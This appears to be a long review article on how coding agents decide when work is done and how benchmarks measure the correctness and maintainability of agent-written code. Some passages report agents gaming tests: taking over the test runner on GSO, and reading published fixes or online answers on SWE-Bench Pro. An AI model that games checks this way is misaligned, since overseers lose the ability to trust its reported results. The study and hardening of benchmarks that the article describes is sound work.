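Agents can game speed tests too. Top models on GSO sometimes stored answers for reuse or took over the program that ran the tests, so the benchmark now has a second score that penalises deceptive optimisations. It can be difficult to tell a trick from a legitimate optimisation. For example, storing the results of earlier calls is useful if real users often repeat the same request, but not if only the benchmark does. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) suggests asking whether the gain would survive if the benchmark's data were replaced with equivalent data, but accepts that tuning a program for one fixed workload can be sound engineering.

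Maintainers don't always check speed either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' performance fixes in real projects. Maintainers merged 41% of them, compared with 80% of human fixes. The researchers measured 30 of the merged agent fixes. Eighteen met the study's criterion for a speedup on the main workload, while nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. A merge shows that a maintainer was satisfied, so it is useful evidence about readability but much weaker evidence about speed.

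### Security

A known vulnerability is easy to express as a test. Suppose a program lets users download reports by name, and someone discovers that requesting `../passwords.txt` returns a file from outside the reports folder. A test that makes this request and checks that the program refuses it will fail before the fix and pass after it.

A patch that rejects any name containing `../` would pass this test, but it might still let an attacker request `/etc/passwd`, which reaches another folder without using `../`. The rule of three doesn't help here because it assumes random inputs, while an attacker looks for the one that works. Security scanners can search code for known risky patterns, but somebody still has to decide which warnings matter and what an attacker could realistically do.

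The additions in FrontierCode 2.0 include security tasks. While checking the benchmark, an agent found a vulnerability in a project's own implementation. A person confirmed it, and Cognition then reported it to the maintainers. Human-reviewed code can therefore be a poor standard for judging security fixes.

### Simplification and documentation

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) uses two common measures of code complexity: the number of lines, excluding comments, and cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of points where the code can branch.

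Neither measure works well as a target. In the refactoring example, removing the duplication lengthened the code from four lines to six. The complexity measure is even more misleading for the leap-year function. If each `and` and `or` counts as a decision, the correct calendar rule has a complexity of 3. The original, faulty rule has a complexity of 1, and so does the lookup table that crashes on every year except the three tested.

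Such measures are more useful for spotting a sudden change in a large codebase. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tracks wordiness and copied code as agents extend a program over several stages.

Deleting code is often the best simplification, and also the riskiest for an agent that relies on tests. Removing a function that nothing uses makes the file easier to read, but if people use the function and no test does, removing it breaks their programs while the suite still passes. A coverage report looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to search for other uses of the function. If the code is part of a public library, those uses may be in programs the agent can't see.

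METR pointed out in its 2025 study that documentation is hard to test because it is mostly prose. A program can check that every public function has a description, that links work and that sample code runs. But if somebody corrects the rule in `is_leap` and leaves the description as "returns true for every year divisible by 4", no test fails. A reader who trusts the description may write code that depends on the old mistake.

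### Architecture

One FrontierCode task shows how two programs can behave identically while one has the better design. The agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints a warning to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted all the lines to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream.

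Today, the user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, and no test of the program's current output could have detected it.

A program can easily check some design rules, such as that a patch changes only certain files, or that the code that draws web pages never accesses the database directly. Whether those are the right rules depends on what people expect to change next, and that information is often not in the repository.

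*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses a model to score each patch 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, design and fit with the repository. A 0 means a fault serious enough to block the merge. The model is instructed to keep these scores separate from whether the patch works, so a patch that passes every test can still score 0 for design.

Some of what reviewers ask for can be tested. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review into tests that run alongside the ordinary ones. In one example, an ordinary test checks that a program leaves certain extra fields out of its output, and a review-based test checks that programs written for the old output format still work. Many of the agents' patches passed the ordinary tests but failed the review-based ones. Maintainers had to notice each requirement before anyone could write a test for it, but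 the test could then check later patches automatically.

### When the old tests are wrong

A compatibility test protects old behaviour that people depend on. Sometimes, though, the old behaviour is exactly what somebody wants to change.

Suppose the maintainers of the calendar program decide that `is_leap` should report an error for any year before 1583, because the modern calendar only began in October 1582. They write a new test that expects an error for 1500. The existing suite contains an old test that expects "true" for 1200, which is divisible by 400. Here are two possible patches:

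| Patch | 1500 must give an error (fail-to-pass) | 1200 must give "true" (existing test) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for every year before 1583 | pass | fail | reject |
| Error for every year before 1583 except 1200 | pass | pass | accept |

The rule rejects the patch the maintainers asked for and accepts one that makes no sense. An agent that isn't allowed to edit tests and must work until they all pass can only finish by writing a patch like the second one.

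SWE-bench mostly avoids this problem because it selects its tests using the finished human fix, which rules out any test the fix made obsolete. A user with a new request has no finished fix, so the obvious choice for P is every test that passes today, including any that the request has made obsolete.

Refactoring can run into the same obstacle. If a test imports `days_in_year` from a particular file, moving the function to a better place makes the test fail, even if users wouldn't notice the move. So refactoring can make a patch fail even though it can't improve the patch's test results. FrontierCode deals with this by having a model adapt the tests to details such as a patch's function names. That makes the grading fairer to unusual solutions, but the adapted tests then need checking in case the model has weakened them.

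Instructions differ on whether agents may change tests. The standard prompt for GSO, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces, tells agents to change only non-test files and keep the program's behaviour the same. That suits GSO because the task is only to make the program faster. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, the project's guidelines tell agents to "always edit or create relevant tests" unless an existing test already covers the change.

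Making tests read-only was one of the more effective protections in ImpossibleBench, but it would also block the change to the calendar program. Whether a test edit is legitimate depends on what the maintainers asked for, which the edit alone doesn't show. Changing the expected result for 1200 from "true" to an error is correct if they want the new rule, but it is test gaming if the agent broke the function and changed the test to hide the failure.

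A user can therefore decide before the run which tests the request makes obsolete. Call this set O. The agent may update the tests in O, and the acceptance rule becomes:

A(π) = 1 if t(π) = 1 for every test t in F and for every test in P that is not in O; otherwise A(π) = 0.

For the calendar program, O contains only the test for 1200, and the sensible patch now passes. The agent shouldn't choose O on its own, because it could then put every inconvenient test there. If the agent finds a conflict that the user didn't foresee, it should name the test, explain why the request contradicts it, and stop.

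Choosing O can still be hard. Another program might depend on `is_leap(1200)` returning "true", perhaps because it applies the modern calendar to all historical dates. The old test can't show whether whoever wrote it meant to promise that behaviour or simply picked a convenient number.

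## What happens when changes accepted on tests alone build up?

The maintainers in METR's study judged each patch separately, but in ordinary work each change builds on the code from earlier ones. Suppose the owner of the calendar program accepts Patch C, which special-cases 1900, and then asks for a function that counts the days between two dates. The agent writes one that calls `is_leap`, tests it on dates in the 2020s and submits it. The new function's own logic is correct, but it counts 366 days from 1 January 2100 to 1 January 2101 instead of 365, because `is_leap` still treats 2100 as a leap year.

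In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often what they call silent misses happen. In a silent miss, an agent submits a request as complete, the request's hidden tests fail, and nobody tells the agent. The next request then starts from the faulty code.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, built BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for changes in which developers had edited code and tests together, and kept those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Language models then wrote a description of each change from its tests, without seeing the developers' code.

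The agent receives one description at a time, edits the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits. Each request opens a new conversation, so the agent can use only the files and their history. After each submission, a grader runs the hidden tests for every request so far. The next request follows even if tests fail, and the agent never learns the results or that it is working on a chain.

Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after request 20.

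| Model | Chains completed | Completed without any miss or regression | Chains with at least one regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
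| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the models completed 51% of chains, but only about 39% without missing a request or breaking a test along the way.

### How small failure rates add up

These agents are good at single requests. When they built on the developers' own code, they completed about 95% of them. But if each request has a probability h of going wrong, the chance that a chain of n requests has no failure at all is

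(1 − h)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of h = 0.05 per request and n = 20 requests, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of chains finish without a failure. That share rises to 54% at a failure rate of 3% and 82% at 1%. For 95% of chains to finish without a failure, an agent could fail only about one request in 390.

The formula fits the results well. In chains that were still clean, the models failed about 3% to 6% of requests, and this rate didn't fall as the chain went on. Given each model's own rate, the formula predicts that model's share of clean chains to within three percentage points.

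Small losses per task therefore do more harm in a long project than on a benchmark of separate tasks. The "twice passed" stopping rule lost about one point in Yang and colleagues' repeat runs. If a rule like that raised the failure rate from 5% to 6%, the share of twenty-request chains with no failures would drop from 36% to 29%.

The share of chains that end up complete, 51%, also depends on what happens after a failure, which the formula doesn't cover. Failures usually remain. Of the tests that failed at some point in the models' first attempts, 27% passed again later, mostly within a request or two. Of the chains that broke, 21% were fully repaired by the end.

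Cuadron and Gupta also report that agents completed 66–84% of the requests within chains. That is lower than a failure rate of a few per cent would suggest, apparently because the figure also counts failures left over from earlier. Every test passed after 73% of requests. New failures appeared after 8.6% of them, and after another 18% the only failures were old ones.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

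An agent may do badly late in a chain because its own code is messy or because that code contains a hidden mistake. Cuadron and Gupta distinguished between these two explanations.

To test whether it matters who wrote the earlier code, they gave each model the same request on two versions of a project. Developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and in the other the model had written them itself, retrying each until it passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the agent's code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on the human code, with an average drop of one point. Verified agent code was therefore nearly as good a base as human code. However, the comparison has to leave out places where the agent never passed the tests, and its code may well be worse there.

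To test verification, they took requests for which an agent had submitted a solution that failed, and let the agent continue to the next request. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, not inherited failures. The table gives the failure rates for the three models that also attempted the same requests on the developers' code.

| Starting point for the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
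|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code, after a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| The agent's code, after a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The developers' code, for the requests that had followed a silent miss | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

Comparing the first two rows exaggerates the damage, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, because they cover the same requests. The difference is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, although the confidence interval for Fable 5 includes zero.

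The faulty code may not fully explain the difference, which persisted even when the next request didn't involve the code for the missed one. The agents that followed a miss also continued an old conversation, while those working on the developers' code started a new one. But starting a new conversation on the faulty code didn't help, so the conversation probably wasn't the cause.

### Why the agents didn't notice

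The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as the others. Their failure rate was 8.3%, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, which implies about 9% for the rest. When code passes the agent's tests but is still wrong, the next request starts from that faulty code.

In 44% of the chains that broke, the first failure included a regression, meaning that something that had worked before stopped working. In 85% of those cases, the agent broke a feature it had written for an earlier request in the same chain, usually with no memory of having written it.

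One case comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels a programmer puts above a function to change what happens to it. Two of them had to work when used alone. Request 9 was to make all three work together. GPT-5.6 Sol saw from the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", so it redesigned them. Its own checks and the hidden test for request 9 passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

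In another case, the agent caused a regression by trying to make the whole suite pass. An early request for lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, was to output no colon after a name. Claude Fable 5 implemented this correctly. Two requests later, in a new conversation, it ran the repository's tests and found two old ones that still required the colon. It put the colon back "so all tests pass", which broke the feature it had delivered. Those two tests belonged in O, the set of tests that a request makes obsolete, but nobody had told the agent this.

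The second case is partly a product of the benchmark. The developers had updated those tests, and BOBA-Bench kept the updates hidden. In a well-run project, the tests for each accepted feature join the suite and protect that feature from the next change. Cuadron and Gupta ran the authorship comparison twice, first with the accepted requests' tests in the repository and then with them hidden. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the success rate on the next request was 4 to 5 points higher when the tests were present. BOBA-Bench is thus closest to a project where nobody adds tests as the code grows. Such a project is plausible, since many agent-written pull requests change code without changing tests, but a careful team should expect a better result than the 51%.

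### Asking another agent to review

A user who doesn't want to check each change could ask a second agent to do it. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting only 8% of the correct implementations, but it accepted 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted fewer wrong implementations (40%) but rejected 58% of the correct ones, so its rejections were almost no help in telling the two apart.

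The task was harder than ordinary code review in one respect. The agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already accepted it, so most obvious mistakes were gone. Some of the "wrong" code may also have failed a test that the description didn't support, and it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for accepting such code.

If an agent reviews code, it should probably use a different model from the one that wrote the code. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of those written by other models.

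### One message that something is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta then tried giving the agent minimal outside help. After each failed request except the last, they sent it the same description again with a message that external verification had failed, but didn't tell it what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request arrived.

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did after a request completed correctly on the first try.

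The share of chains with a regression also rose, from about 35% to 41%. Both figures can rise together because a chain counts as having a regression even if the agent later repairs it. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the new conversation, in which the agent has to explore the code again before it can fix it. The increase was clear for only four models.

Naming the failing tests worked much better than the bare message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when it had the names, compared with 16.8% when it didn't. Repeating the bare message for four rounds raised the repair rate only to 28.8%. Test names reveal part of what the grader checks, so some of those repairs may fit the tests better than they fit the request.

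Accurate messages seem to help even when a few false rejections are mixed in. On 100 of the chains, Opus 5.5 completed 69% with no messages and 76% with accurate ones. When it also got a false rejection for one in ten correct submissions, it completed 71%. When half of its correct submissions were falsely rejected, it completed 67%, no better than with no messages. These figures come from single attempts, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

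In the main experiment, the message was always right because it came from the hidden tests. A person who tries out the program will miss some failures that those tests catch, but can say what went wrong, which the experiment suggests helps more than several rounds of "try again".

### What BOBA-Bench leaves out

BOBA-Bench measures whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it is readable or what a user wanted, so a chain could pass the tests for all 20 requests and leave a codebase that no maintainer would accept.

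The descriptions are another weak point. Models wrote them, and reviewers from three model families had to accept the same text, but no human review has been published. When two models attempted the descriptions separately, starting from the developers' code, both failed every attempt at about one in five. A model examined the causes of 4,787 failures and confirmed that in 795 of them (17%), a hidden test was stricter than the description or contradicted it. Those would be false rejections. If a sixth of failures at a 5% rate were the benchmark's fault, the true rate would be 4.2%. About 43% of chains would then finish without a failure instead of 36%, so the compounding would still be severe.

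The models also tended to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed on a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5% if the positions were unrelated. Either hard requests or faulty ones would produce this pattern.

All the projects are in Python, and most are small. The median chain starts from about 1,200 lines of code. Agents in real use may also remember more than the ones tested. In earlier runs where one conversation lasted for the whole chain, Fable 5 got every request right in 66% of chains, compared with 36% on its first attempts with new conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 44% and 33%. Cuadron and Gupta warn that the two sets of runs aren't interchangeable, but Fable 5's 30-point gap is hard to dismiss, and forgetting probably explains some of what they attribute to missing verification.

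### Is agent-written code harder to build on?

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring answer about authorship than Cuadron and Gupta did. Their method, CodeThread, splits a benchmark task into two steps. They first removed the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them, keeping a rewrite only if it passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the benchmark's issue. The same model then attempted that issue twice, once on its own version of the code and once on the human version.

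They built 1,377 of these tasks from four benchmarks and ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The individual figures are rough, because each model ran once per task and condition, and one benchmark had only 16 tasks that could be compared across all the models. The overall pattern is more convincing. In the 454 cases where only one of the two versions led to a solution, it was the human version 64% of the time.

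Changes to how the agent's code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted these failures, while the complexity and length of its first patch did not. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human code raised an error, and no existing test would fail. Where the agent's code had such a change, the odds that only the human version led to a solution were 1.8 times as high. But the full statistical model explained little of the variation, and a judge model could trace the failing test back to the change in only about a fifth of the cases examined.

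The contrast with BOBA-Bench is smaller than it appears from the headline figures, because the 13.1 points is a maximum and Cuadron and Gupta's one point is an average. The plain average drop across Patel and colleagues' 16 combinations is about 4 points, and three of the eleven models in BOBA-Bench dropped by 3 to 4 points.

Some real difference between the two studies probably remains. Patel and colleagues used older models, and their second task was designed to depend on the rewritten functions, while only 29% of requests in BOBA-Bench use something that the previous request introduced. "Verified" also means different things in the two studies. Agent code in BOBA-Bench had passed hidden tests written for each new feature, while agent code in CodeThread had passed the tests that already existed, which can easily miss a change in error handling. On that reading, both studies support the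 view that agent code is a good base to the extent that somebody has checked it.

### Longer histories and structural decay

SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone also follow agents through a project's history, but they don't separate authorship from undetected mistakes.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. The two versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 saved changes apart. Two agents have up to 20 rounds to turn the old version into one that passes the new version's tests. In each round, the first agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the second implements them. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) used a larger published release of SWE-CI with 226 tasks.

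The score compares the number of tests that pass after each round with the number at the start and the number in the target version. If the old code passes 40 tests and the target passes 60, a round that ends with 50 passes scores 0.5. If the agent falls below 40, the score is negative. The benchmark then averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaᴺ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

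where aᵢ (written aᴺ for the last round) is the score after round i, and γ is 1 for a plain average or higher to favour later rounds. Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 over three rounds, and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The first has the better plain average, 0.67 against 0.63. With γ = 2, the second wins by 0.79 to 0.59.

Chen, Xu and colleagues seem too generous in treating a high score with γ above 1 as a sign of maintainable code. The tests that remain in late rounds are the ones the agent couldn't pass earlier, so slow progress may only mean that those tests are hard. Their count of regressions is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than 25% of tasks without a regression in any round, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

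Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, grouped the changes in seven projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, and had agents work through them in dependency order. The score combines how much of the new behaviour works and how well the agent avoids regressions. The best result was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with over 80% on isolated tasks. No model fully completed more than about 13% of milestones. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate but didn't get correspondingly better at protecting what already worked.

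In SWE-Milestone, as in BOBA-Bench, failed work stays in the code. Cuadron and Gupta object that the resulting drop from 80% to 38% mixes the effect of building on agent-written code with the effect of building on a mistake nobody caught. The drop is therefore good evidence that sequences of changes are hard, but it tells us little about why.

SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al., 2026) is the benchmark aimed most directly at structural decay. It tracks wordiness and loss of structure as a program grows, using 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. According to Cuadron and Gupta, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of stages on the strict measure, and the best result on a looser measure was 28.1%. These solve rates show how hard the stages are, not how much the code decays.

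### Three things called maintainability

| Benchmark | Size | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | 280 chains of 20 requests | Correctness of later changes | 51% of chains completed |
| CodeThread | 1,377 two-step tasks | Correctness of a later change, on agent and human code | Up to 13.1 points lower on agent code |
| SWE-CI | 100 tasks of up to 20 rounds | Correctness over time, regressions and code style | Most models avoided regressions in under 25% of tasks |
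| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones | Correctness of later changes, including regressions | At most 38%, against over 80% on isolated tasks |
| SlopCodeBench | 196 stages of 36 problems | Structural decay, and correctness at each stage | At most 14.8% of stages solved on the strict measure |

Correct code can still be poorly structured. On the tasks that agents solved in SWE-CI, 15 of the 20 models beat the human code on a check of surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, however, added complexity didn't predict which follow-up tasks would fail.

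A finding that agent code is more complex doesn't contradict BOBA-Bench's finding that verified agent code is a good base, because BOBA-Bench measures only whether an agent's next change passes its tests. One follow-up may be too short for complexity to do harm, or agents may cope with complex code better than people do, but neither study can show whether either explanation is right.

Effort is the least studied of the three. Cuadron and Gupta counted model calls, and Patel and colleagues found that failures on agent code were associated with longer follow-up patches, but both results concern agents' effort. Measuring how much harder human developers have to work on agent-written code would require recruiting many of them, which Patel and colleagues considered infeasible for their study. None of these five benchmarks would detect a problem if each change to a codebase took its maintainers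 twice as long as the one before but still passed the tests.

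## Which added checks make the stopping criterion more reliable?

No single check fixes every failure of the stopping criterion, because the failures have different causes. Better tests can catch bugs that the existing suite misses, but they won't stop an agent from looking up the answer or make its code easier to maintain.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a suite notices mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) gives the standard terms. Each altered copy is a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if the tests give a different result on it, and otherwise the mutant survives. Then

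mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants.

Suppose the calendar program has the correct rule, and its suite still tests only 1900, 2024 and 2023:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

| Change | Result | A test that would kill it |
|---|---|---|
| First `==` becomes `!=` | killed by 2024 | |
| `and` becomes `or` | killed by 2023 | |
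| `or` becomes `and` | killed by 2024 | |
| `or year % 400 == 0` disappears | survives | 2000 |
| `year % 4` becomes `year % 2` | survives | 2022 |
| `year % 100` becomes `year % 25` | survives | none |

The tests run every line but catch only three of the six mutants, for a score of 50%. Two of the others survive because tests are missing. The third behaves exactly like the original, because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100. Excluding it raises the score to 3/5, or 60%, and adding tests for 2000 and 2022 raises it to 100%.

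Patch C, which special-cases 1900, would still pass all five tests. A perfect score covers only the kinds of mistake that the tool tried.

The mutation score is still much stricter than coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%. The main drawback is computing time. If a suite takes two minutes, running it on 1,000 mutants takes 33 hours on one machine, so it makes sense to mutate only the code that matters for the task.

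*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied 101,123 Java tests written by 11 models. Mutation scores were informative when the code was correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. But mutation testing requires a passing suite, so it excludes any test that exposes a bug already in the code. It therefore works well for strengthening a suite before an agent starts work, but poorly for deciding whether the agent's new code is right.

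### Testing many inputs at once

A property-based test states something that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates inputs to look for an exception. This one uses Hypothesis, a Python library, to test century years:

```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=16, max_value=99))
def test_centuries(c):
    assert is_leap(100 * c) == (c % 4 == 0)
```

The first line generates values of `c` from 16 to 99, which stand for the century years 1600, 1700 and so on up to 9900. Patch C gets 62 of these 84 years wrong, so Hypothesis, which tries 100 inputs by default, will almost certainly catch the bug. If it drew 100 years at random from all years, the chance of catching the bug would be only about 53%.

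This property nearly restates the calendar rule, so a programmer who misunderstands the rule will write the wrong test. Other properties require less knowledge. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so `is_leap(year)` should equal `is_leap(year + 400)`. Patch C fails this test because it returns false for 1900 and true for 2300. The original faulty function passes because it is wrong about both years.

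In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write property-based tests for ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had made independently. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were waiting for a reply.

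Unfiltered alarms are less reliable. Naziri and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation of the same agent in which researchers judged only 28 of 50 sampled alarms to be real bugs, even after a model had ranked the alarms and removed the bottom fifth. If such a test is part of the stopping criterion, a false alarm makes the agent change working code. Somebody should therefore approve the property being tested before the test can block a patch.

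### Comparing with another program

A program that already does the job can also supply the expected answer, as GCC did for Carlini's compiler. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train agents that rebuild existing programs. It runs the original and the rebuilt version on the same inputs and compares the results. It also discards tests that the original fails, that give different results when repeated, or that a dummy program passes. Even so, a pass shows only that the two programs agree on the inputs tested.

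This check suits refactoring because the old version of the code is the reference. A script can run both versions on thousands of generated inputs and report any difference. This gives much stronger evidence that the behaviour hasn't changed than a small test suite does, though it can't show that the new code is better.

### Hardening tests with plausible wrong patches

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses a language model to write mutants that are more like coding agents' mistakes than a swap of `or` for `and` is. These include patches that hide a bug's symptom or fix only the reported case.

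In one example, a sympy bug left out the brackets around a fraction, which changed its value. Three tests all failed on the old code but differed in which patches they accepted. A "rigorous" test checked the exact output, accepted the human fix and rejected a plausible wrong patch. A "lax" test checked only that the output had changed, so it accepted both. A "misaligned" test required the wrong patch's output and rejected the human fix.

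When working towards a rigorous test, GPT-5 mini solved 8.5 percentage points more tasks than with no test. A lax test made no difference, and a misaligned one reduced the share solved by 3.6 points. Lax and rigorous tests both meet the usual fail-to-pass standard, so a user can't rely on that standard to distinguish them.

When the agent wrote the fix and the test together, it left 166 of 433 tasks unsolved. In 80 of those, the agent's wrong fix passed its test, even though the test was a valid fail-to-pass test. In the other 86, both the fix and the test were wrong. That is almost twice as many as we would expect if the errors were unrelated, which suggests that the same misreading of the bug report often caused both errors.

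The study's own method, CoHarden, makes the agent write a test before editing the program. The agent then writes a fix, a model produces up to 12 wrong variants of the fix, and the agent tightens the test to reject any variants that pass it.

| Method, with GPT-5 mini | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and test written together | 61.4% | $0.56 |
| CoHarden | 69.4% | $0.84 |
| CoHarden without writing the test first | 62.4% | not reported |
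| CoHarden without the hardening rounds | 61.0% | not reported |

Five rounds of plain self-revision, in the style of a Ralph loop, reached 63.8%, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.9 points from CoHarden, while the cost per task rose from $13.99 to $18.07. Most of the benefit came by the second round. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests that later rounds helped little because the test and the fix keep adapting to each other, so a mistake they share goes unnoticed.

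### Stricter tests also reject good patches

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both kinds of error. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, had agents write tests from the bug reports, and ran those tests on the patches. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% and accepted 76.5%. If 60 out of 100 patches were correct and these averages applied, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 30 correct patches and 5 wrong ones, and Opus 4.8's would accept about 46 correct and 10 wrong. The stricter tests suit a user choosing among many finished patches. They are a bad stopping criterion for an agent that must keep editing until they pass, because they would make it keep editing about half of the patches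 that were already correct.

The best agent's tests judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. That standard is strict, since the average task has 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. Some of the errors may also be in the official tests. In one task, the official tests check the order of some network addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't. Its test also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. The bug report mentioned neither requirement.

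Tests written by models that can see the human fix have a similar problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified, first to cover code that the existing tests miss, then to reject wrong patches that look plausible. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS developers found new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks that depended on details of the human fix, and revised or removed them. The final suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, though some of those rejected patches may be correct.

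*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) measures the effect of a test requirement that the task description doesn't support by loosening only that requirement and regrading the existing patches. The loosened test must still fail on the old code, and every patch that passed before must still pass. Because loosening any test can let more patches through, the paper also loosens tests on control tasks for comparison.

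### Keeping the grading out of the agent's reach

Making test files read-only stops an agent from editing them, as ImpossibleBench showed, but the agent may still be able to change the software that runs the tests. It is safer to apply the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository in a new container and run the original tests there.

When the tests run in a new container, the grader should copy in only the files the agent was allowed to change. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a setup that copied in the agent's whole project folder, so tests the agent had submitted could replace the real ones.

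A separate environment also doesn't help if the agent can look up the answer while it works. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used models to audit 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, they counted the tasks on which at least one passing run had gamed the benchmark:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed gaming |
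|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the gaming involved reading the published fix in the project's version history. The sharp drop for the newest models is encouraging, but the researchers didn't give every model the same access to that history or to the internet, so the models may have changed less than the table suggests. The audit's accuracy is also uncertain. Two researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the audit matched their labels on all 31.

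Luo and colleagues then repaired three tasks. On the first, they had to remove the fix from the history inside the container. Editing the configuration field that pointed to the fix would not have helped, because the test runner ignored that field. On the second, three models had found the same answer in different places online, so the researchers cut off network access instead of blocking each address. Only one of nine new runs then passed, and it solved the task legitimately.

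The third repair seemed to work when the researchers replayed the recorded shortcut, but in one of seven new runs, an agent found another copy of the protected file. New runs can show whether agents find another shortcut and whether they can still solve the task honestly, while a replay shows only that the old shortcut is blocked.

### Why a hidden suite wears out

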